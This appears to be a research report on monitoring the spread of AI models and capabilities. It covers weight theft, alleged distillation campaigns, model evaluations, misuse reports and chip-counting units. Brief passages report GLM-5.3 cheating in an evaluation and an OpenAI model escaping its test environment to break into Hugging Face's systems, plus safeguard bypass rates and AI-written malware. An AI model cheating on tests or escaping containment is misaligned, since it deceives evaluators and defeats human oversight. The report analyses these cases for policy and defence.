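False alarms become a serious problem when someone searches a whole website for copied models. If 20 of 1,000 models are secret copies, a test that catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 17 correct matches and about 10 false ones. The search is also a lot of work, since comparing 200,000 models with just 100 well-known possible parents takes 20 million comparisons. Casper and colleagues note that people may upload thousands of new models a day.

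They also list cases that are harder to trace. Developers can merge several models into one, and existing methods handle merged models poorly. Most methods also can't compare models with different designs, so they miss many cases of distillation. A developer can embed a watermark, a hidden pattern meant to identify the model, but ordinary changes such as compression or further training can make current watermarks undetectable. Casper and colleagues checked the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, and none mentioned a technique for establishing a model's origin.

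In July 2025 an unidentified group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied the accusation. The correlation's value as evidence depends on how often unrelated models score just as high, which is why Zhu and colleagues needed the shuffled pairs.

### Leaks and theft of secret weights

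The theft of secret weights involves no seller, shipment or customs form, but the developer's network logs may show the transfer. Developers can also make theft slower and easier to notice by limiting outgoing traffic. At 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte takes nearly 12 days to transfer. Outsiders can't see any of this, so the public usually learns of a theft only if the developer, a government or the thief reveals it.

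The two best-known leaks were discovered because somebody posted the files. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and about a week later they appeared on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both developers had already shared the weights outside the company before they leaked.

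These cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens. A spy agency that obtained a leading model would use it in secret, and the victim might not disclose the theft. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public found out only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024, so an outsider watching for disclosures would have missed the break-in for more than a year. According to the Times, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

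Output tests are of limited use in detecting theft. Suppose a service in Shanghai gives answers very similar to those of Claude, the model family made by the American company Anthropic. The operator may have stolen Claude's weights, trained its own model on Claude's answers, or be forwarding its customers' questions to Claude through an account in another country. A whole industry resells access in this way, which is far easier than stealing a terabyte of closely guarded files.

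### What the laboratories say about distillation

Developers routinely use distillation to train small, cheap models on the outputs of their own large ones. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. Outsiders can see almost none of this, but the competitor can, because every question and answer passes through its servers.

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

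| Developer | Exchanges | Main evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts with shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request and infrastructure data; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

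Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A single request, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, might look harmless, so Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations on the same request, spread over hundreds of accounts and aimed at one narrow skill.

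The MiniMax case is probably the strongest, because Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This shift is much easier to explain as deliberate copying than as normal use. In the DeepSeek and Moonshot cases, a match with an employee suggests who sent the requests but not what the company did with the answers.

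It is also hard to judge how much the answers helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are tiny compared with the trillions of words in a modern training set. But DeepSeek's report on its R1 model describes a late stage of training that used about 800,000 examples, where 150,000 good answers could make a real difference. Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its figures for the number of exchanges don't establish that.

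The alleged scale of distillation grew during 2026. In June, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three developers. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The number of accounts is therefore a bad measure of distillation, since the February cases involved far more accounts but much less traffic.

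Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case that involved its newest and most powerful classes of model, Fable and Mythos, was one of distillation.

Others have since made similar accusations. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September. Earlier that month, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies went further than Anthropic had in February, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and saying that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

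The agencies' advisory makes the accusation more credible, but it may not be independent evidence, because Anthropic says it shares its technical data with the authorities. The companies' raw logs are not public, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used its February statement to argue for chip controls, which it has long supported. None of this makes the accusations false. Several companies and agencies have now publicly made similar claims, and the details are specific enough that a false claim would be risky to publish.

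The Chinese replies have mostly addressed motives. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published an article about the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". He is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures in September if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

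Even the laboratories may see less in future because, as Martindale points out, a developer can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The model's owner would then see only genuine use by its customers.

### Military tenders for AI models

Chinese military units sometimes name the models they want in tenders, much as they name chips. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

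The notices are most informative about intended uses. McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help it command groups of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and other models and offer "intelligent attack".

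A model's name in a tender can also hide which model it was derived from. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 planned to run a model it called "DeepSeek-70B". This was almost certainly the 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1. If so, a Chinese military laboratory was planning to use a model derived from an American one, and a keyword search for "Llama" would have missed the tender.

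Research papers can fill some of these gaps, because their authors usually name the model they started from. In 2024 Reuters found a paper in which researchers linked to the PLA described building a military tool, ChatBIT, on Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Özcan and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce.

A count of tenders will miss much of the military's use of open-weight models, probably more than it misses for chips. The weights are free, so a unit needs a tender only if it wants to pay a contractor to build something around them. A unit with its own programmers can download the model and publish nothing. As with chips, a tender doesn't prove that anyone delivered a working system. McFaul and Bresnick accept that their documents don't support comprehensive claims about the PLA's adoption of AI.

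### The US control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send certain model weights to any other country. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), this requirement applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. That much computation would take 30,000 H100s about three months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

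The control exempted published weights, in line with the general US export policy of not restricting published software and technology. A company could have needed a licence to send a secret model to one customer in Brazil, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The control also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. Every strong open release, including any from China, would therefore have freed some closed models from the control.

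Officials would have refused licences by default for the weights that remained covered, unless the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan or Germany. Companies based in those places could have received weights without a licence if they met security requirements for storing them. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on controlled American chips.

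Two days before companies had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, but the control stayed in the regulations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, confirmed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. Anyone who looked it up in the summer of 2026 would have found a licence requirement for weights, although officials had instructions to ignore that requirement. The November 2026 rule removed it.

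Enforcing the control would have done little for open source monitoring. Anyone who stole weights would not have applied for a licence. Companies would have had to tell BIS about lawful transfers of secret weights, such as an American developer's plan to install its model in a foreign data centre, but BIS keeps licence applications confidential.

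## How can outsiders tell that a dangerous capability has spread?

Anyone with enough chips can download a published model and test whether it can do something harmful, but nobody can follow every copy. To show that a dangerous capability has reached dangerous people, researchers also need to establish that a particular person or group has the model and has used it to cause harm.

Evidence that a dangerous capability exists is easy to mistake for evidence that criminals have it. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used a small open-weight model from OpenAI to write its attack code. It turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning service. ESET was right that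 an open-weight model could write such code, but it had not found a criminal who had the program or a victim of it.

| What researchers want to establish | Main open evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do harm | Tests of the downloaded weights | Tests are simpler than real attacks |
| An actor has the model | Tenders, research papers, malware that names the model | Most people who download a model leave no public trace |
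| The actor has used it | Threat reports, incident databases, recovered weapons | Somebody has to notice the AI and choose to report it |

### How to test a downloaded model

Governments publish some of the most detailed tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the test. They repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that they had set the model up properly. Then they gave it software tools, a fixed amount of computation and a set of tasks.

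One set of hacking tasks uses 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. A model scores points for each stage it completes towards a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability, earned 57%. CAISI later scored Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, at 32%.

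The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short tasks and on simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a plan for that long.

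Private companies run similar tests. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed 3 of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. A commercial product would need to succeed more reliably, but an attacker who can afford to retry may need only one success.

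### From scores to a lag

A score of 21% means little to someone who has to prepare for attacks. Researchers therefore often convert scores into a lag, which is the time between a closed model's reaching a certain level and an open-weight model's matching it:

lag = date the open model's weights came out − date a closed model first scored as high

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, trailed closed models. Its weights came out on 4 November, and it scored 337 on a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days, which is the basis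 for Raschka's figure of about three months.

To get one score from many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school exams. It assumes that every model has an ability and every task a difficulty, measured on the same scale, and that only the difference between them matters:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI sets the scale so that an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The method can compare models that took partly different tests because it gives more credit for hard tasks than for easy ones.

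The published lags vary widely:

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best models since January | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 |
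| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 by December |

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability by some measurements but not by others. The last two rows seem to suggest a larger lag in hacking, but they cover different models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, while Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index. The hacking result could not have included Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 19 days after Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed that result. In May, Epoch AI had found a general lag of only four months, which does suggest that hacking trails. But CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, perhaps because the model is unusually good at coding.

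The result also depends on the date we count back from. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, but the weights were still not out four days later, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Counting back six and a half months from mid-August gives about the beginning of February, when the best closed models were much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, while counting back from mid-October gives about the beginning of April, just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

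Public tests probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the questions. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI had kept private, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Raschka also points out that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

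AISI estimated that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged in hacking by 6 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 7 months in 2026. It tested only two leading models for the later figure, and says the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview as quickly.

### Why released models can do more than tests show

A test measures what one team got out of a model with a limited budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the hacking tasks that take human experts about 3.1 hours. When researchers let it retry its failures with a much larger budget, the task length rose to 10.5 hours. AISI says its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because its staff did not try to optimise them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that tests of a model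 without good tools "materially" understate the risk. Booz Allen is a defence contractor with an interest in that conclusion, but the results with larger budgets also suggest that limited tests understate what models can do.

Further training can also add abilities after a model's release. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Z.ai says that both models have the same base model and that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from later training. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had the same starting point as Z.ai. Most would have lacked Z.ai's data, staff and chips, but a well-funded government might not have.

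A company that runs its own model can block requests and ban users, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. Refusals trained into the model remain. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

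Some of the harshest figures on safeguards come from Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer. Its study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Casper and colleagues note that people can undo the safeguards in any model with enough further training, so the exact figures matter less than they seem to. A high refusal rate in a downloadable model shows only that casual misuse takes some effort.

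Tests can also exaggerate what a model can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model reached some of its correct answers in Irregular's evaluation by cheating. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do under the same conditions with more effort, but not on the damage it could do outside the laboratory.

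Researchers can check whether a model has a dangerous capability by testing it on real software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes for the Firefox browser to produce working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have had to lure victims to a malicious website.

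### Biological design tools

Hacking is relatively easy to test because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In biology, the decisive test would be to make something dangerous, so evaluators rely on indirect evidence. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology and found that it answered more often, and in more detail, than American models did. CAISI did not check in this test whether the answers were correct, so confident but wrong answers would also have counted.

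Biological design tools are models trained mainly on DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them, for example, to predict a protein's shape or to design a new protein. Many come from universities, and their developers often publish everything.

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They identified 1,107 tools, assessed 57 of the most advanced and put 13 in their highest category of concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open. An earlier Epoch AI survey of about 375 biological models found that only 3% had any safeguards.

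These surveys show which tools are available and how few safeguards they have. Thirteen of the 57 tools were worrying, but the 57 were among the most advanced, so the same proportion cannot be assumed for all 1,107. The surveys do not show who has downloaded the tools or why. An attacker would also need laboratory skills and materials, which a survey of software cannot measure.

### Who has the model?

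More and more groups have the hardware to run a strong published model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights, so persuading one developer to stop publishing would not end the supply.

Western security agencies seem to have accepted that nobody can now confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. In 2026, the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI and cyber threats, which Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets as an admission of this.

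It is much harder to show that a particular group has a particular model. Military tenders and research papers sometimes name the model, but criminals publish neither, and download counts don't show who downloaded it.

Malware occasionally provides evidence that a dangerous capability has spread. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, analysed malware called LAMEHUG that attackers had sent to Ukrainian officials. It used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write the commands it ran on the victim's computer. CERT-UA attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. This single case is evidence of ability, possession and use. But investigators could identify the model only because the malware accessed it through Hugging Face's online service and included the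 model's name. If the hackers had run the model on their own server, the malware might have contained only an unfamiliar internet address.

### What misuse reports include and leave out

AI companies publish the most detailed accounts of misuse, as they do of distillation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work, and said only a few of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024.

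AI companies choose which misuse cases to publish, and outsiders can't check how many they left out. A rise in published cases could mean more misuse, or that a company has hired more investigators. A company that looks hard for misuse may also appear to have a worse problem than one that doesn't look.

Each AI company can see misuse only on its own service. Suppose a gang uses Claude to write malware until Anthropic notices and closes its accounts. The gang then downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on a rented server. Anthropic can report one disrupted gang, but the later attacks will not appear in any AI company's report, because the requests never reach a company that is looking for misuse. The server's owner could see how hard the chips were working but would not normally read what the model wrote. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, would not know about the attacks either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's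 new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged before publishing the weights that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model. If criminals move from closed models to open-weight ones, the companies' reports could show misuse falling while it was rising.

Incident databases gather cases from many sources, mostly the press. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, and its editors decide what to include. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Many entries concern problems such as fake images, unsafe chatbots and self-driving cars, so the total is a poor measure of the spread of dangerous capabilities. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that finds incidents automatically in news articles, but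 neither can include an attack that journalists don't know about.

Security firms investigate break-ins directly, so they can find attacks that AI companies miss. But they mainly see their customers' networks and the malware people send them, and stolen data looks the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. They also sell protection against the threats they describe. Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that attackers clearly used AI for fraudulent emails, cloned websites and parts of some attacks. He had seen little evidence that attackers commonly used AI to create attacks on previously unknown flaws, and thought that old, unpatched flaws still worked well enough for them.

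Lists of cases can also mix very different events. Booz Allen puts the Chinese espionage campaign next to a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That incident was a serious failure of control, but no hostile group was using the model, so it is not evidence that anyone new had gained the capability.

### AI processors in recovered drones

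Wreckage can provide firmer evidence of use. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U contained a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small AI processor made for robots and other machines. The service said the drone could use it to find and select targets without a human operator. Investigators with such a drone can show that Russia had the processor and put it in a weapon, and the markings may help them trace the supplier.

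The processor doesn't show how well the drone recognises a target, or whether it was flying on its own when it crashed. Investigators would need to recover the drone's software or flight records to learn that. Ukraine also chooses which finds to announce and has an interest in publicising Western parts in Russian weapons. Without a count of the recovered drones that had no AI processor, the announcements don't show how common the technology is.

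Drones are also a poor guide to the spread of the most powerful models. Even the strongest Jetson Orin has only about 7% of an H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations. It can recognise a vehicle in a video but could not run a model like GLM-5.3.

### Lag, training compute or observed harm?

Because evidence of use is so patchy, researchers disagree about what should count as a warning. Some governments have relied on training compute, because a developer knows it before release and outsiders can sometimes estimate it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

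Training compute is becoming a worse guide to the abilities of downloadable models. If GLM-5.3's later training took much less computation than training its base model, the two GLM models would have almost the same training compute, despite the large difference in hacking ability. Training compute can also understate the abilities of a distilled model. Biological design tools need a different threshold. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. Özcan and colleagues still consider a model's size a useful proxy for its abilities, though no longer a perfect one.

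AISI favours the lag between closed and open-weight models as a measure because defenders can use it to estimate how long they have to prepare. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI's lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues think it has reached that kind of ability. This was a good forecast, but it is only one, and the lag is useful only after somebody has recognised that a closed model is dangerous. It also doesn't show how much damage will follow.

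Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, puts more weight on observed harm. In early October he had argued that people who feared open-weight models were making a testable prediction, and that there was little public evidence of major change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Later that month there was a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October". Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it.

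A surge in disclosed software flaws doesn't prove that a dangerous capability has spread. Defenders often report flaws to get them fixed, so a surge can mean that AI is making software safer in the long run. Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company after safeguards prevented American models from helping.

Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety, since capabilities may advance faster than evidence of harm. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries most about criminals who run capable models privately and use them at every stage of an attack. Outsiders are least likely to detect this kind of use. So Lambert's test would probably catch a sudden collapse of important systems but could miss a gradual rise in ordinary crime whose victims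 never learn that AI was involved.

The lag is a better warning sign than observed harm for deciding when to strengthen defences, because it gives defenders a date before the harm begins. Observed harm is more useful afterwards, for checking whether the preparations were worthwhile. To make that check more reliable, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used whenever the evidence shows it, as CERT-UA did with LAMEHUG.

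## In what unit should transfers be counted?

To compare countries or years, a researcher has to add up transfers of different kinds of items. Six fighter jets and 50 armoured vehicles make 56 items, but that total is a poor measure of military strength. Chip trackers now face this problem, which arms trackers dealt with decades ago.

### Why SIPRI doesn't use prices

SIPRI's *Sources and methods for arms transfers data* gives three reasons for not counting arms transfers in money. Many deals have no reliable published price. When there is one, it usually covers a whole package, which may include spare parts, ammunition and training. The terms of loans and discounts often stay secret. Counting in money would also value a squadron of jets given as military aid at zero.

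*Measuring International Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Bromley and Simmel, 2012) gives examples of how prices can mislead. A reported $3 billion deal for 345 helicopters included $2 billion for 20 years of support. Chile paid Germany €7.3 million for 146 used infantry fighting vehicles, or €50,000 each, about the price of a large family car.

SIPRI instead tries to measure a weapon's worth as a military resource, in trend-indicator values (TIV). It starts with a core set of weapons whose production costs are public, and assumes that cost roughly reflects military worth. An aircraft that costs $10 million to produce then counts for twice as much as one that costs $5 million. According to the World Peace Foundation, most of these core weapons are American and SIPRI values them in constant 1990 prices.

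When a weapon's cost is unknown, SIPRI's staff find the most similar core weapon from the same period. They compare weight, speed, range and payload, then features such as electronics, engines and armament. They value a used weapon at 40% of a new one, or 66% if the supplier has significantly refurbished or modified it. The table shows three of SIPRI's calculations.

| Delivery | One new item (million TIV) | Value used (million TIV) | Total (million TIV) |
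|---|---|---|---|
| 6 new Rafale fighters, France to Qatar, 2021 | 55 | 55 | 330 |
| 50 used Centauro armoured vehicles, Italy to Jordan, 2021 | 2.25 | 0.9 (40%) | 45 |
| 59 refurbished Leopard 2 tanks, Germany to Singapore, 2011 | 4 | 2.64 (66%) | 156 |

On this measure the six jets outweigh the 50 armoured vehicles by more than seven to one.

### What critics say about the TIV

The most common mistake is to read the TIV as money. Holtom and colleagues show why people make it with figures for German arms deliveries in 2011, which SIPRI put at 1.2 billion TIV, the US Congressional Research Service at $1.6 billion and the German government at $1.65 billion. The figures were close by coincidence, since the three sources used different definitions of arms as well as different units. SIPRI warns against comparing TIVs with GDP, military budgets or sales figures. SIPRI uses five-year averages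 to identify trends because single years can also mislead. Germany's total, for example, had been 2.5 billion TIV in 2010.

In 2018 the World Peace Foundation made the more serious criticism that SIPRI did not disclose its criteria for comparing weapons, that one staff member decided the values, and that nobody had reviewed them since the early 2000s. SIPRI gave Russia's Su-30MK the same value as the American F-35, a newer stealth aircraft. The foundation still considered the TIV the best available measure of the volume of arms transfers.

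SIPRI concedes that the TIV has other limits. A jet is more useful to a well-trained air force than to a poorly trained one, but its TIV is the same for both. The price of a core weapon may include a hidden subsidy to its manufacturer, and two used tanks can be in very different condition.

*Exploring Dependence Structures in the International Arms Trade Network* (2018) uses the TIV despite these weaknesses because it is consistent over time and allows comparison between types of weapon. *Separable and Semiparametric Network-based Counting Processes* (2020) avoids it by counting only combat aircraft. The TIV is more reliable for tracking trends than for ranking countries. If SIPRI overvalues the Su-30MK by the same amount every year, Russia's total will be too high, but the change from year to year may still be about right.

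### Two units for chips

Chip makers publish their products' speeds, so researchers can convert chips into a common unit with less guesswork than SIPRI needs for tanks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses this formula:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The peak has to be the "dense" figure. Manufacturers often advertise a number twice as high, which a chip can reach only by skipping some of the calculations. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many dense operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because developers now commonly use them, and the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

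US regulators use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

They take the highest result across all number lengths. An H100 scores the same with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones because it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

The table uses Nvidia's specifications. The figures for the B200 and B300 are for chips in Nvidia's 72-chip systems.

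| Chip | H100e | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1 | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| H200 | 1 | 15,800 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 8.0 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 60,000 | 8.0 |

Epoch AI says the choice between these units rarely matters, and that is true for most chips. The B300 is an exception because Nvidia made it especially fast at 4-bit operations. It counts as 2.5 H100s in Epoch AI's unit but as 3.8 in the regulators'.

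The US government collects its own data in TPP. The export regulations, as republished by the website CustomsMobile, require anyone applying for a licence to export AI chips to state the total TPP of each item. To compare a public estimate with official figures, if the government ever releases them, outsiders will need to record which chip models were transferred.

The United States has also had to change its unit before. Officials had found that using short numbers could inflate a computer's score, so the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a measure based on 64-bit operations. AI developers later found that short numbers were good enough for most of their work, so a 64-bit measure would now leave out most of what an AI chip does.

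### Is one case 8, 10 or 14 times as large as another?

Two cases in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions show how much the choice of unit matters. One involves Super Micro, and the other involves Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore.

| Unit | Super Micro | Aperia | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 80,000 | 10,000 | 8 |
| H100e | 141,000 | 10,000 | 14 |
| Dollars, at the manufacturer's price | $2.5 billion | $250 million | 10 |

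The ratios differ because Epoch AI assumes that all of Aperia's chips were H100s and about half of Super Micro's were B200s. A B200 does about 2.5 times as much computation as an H100 but doesn't cost 2.5 times as much. Of the three figures, 14 is the best measure of how much computing power China gained. An inspector who has to find the chips would care more about the number of chips.

Epoch AI seems to have calculated the number of chips from the dollar values, so the three rows are probably not independent measurements. Both of Aperia's figures fit a price of exactly $25,000 per H100, and Super Micro's fit if a B200 costs $37,500. If it did, the counts depend on whether the money bought chips alone or complete servers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the chips alone. At that markup, $250 million would buy about 7,200 chips in servers,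 not 10,000.

Dollars are an even worse unit when the price comes from the grey market. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. One trader's roughly 2,000 chips were worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on resale. Buyers pay the difference because the chips are scarce and smuggling them is risky. Better enforcement increases both the scarcity and the risk, so it can make smuggling look bigger when measured in dollars. If a crackdown cut the number of smuggled chips by a quarter but raised their price by half, the value of the trade would rise by 12.5%.

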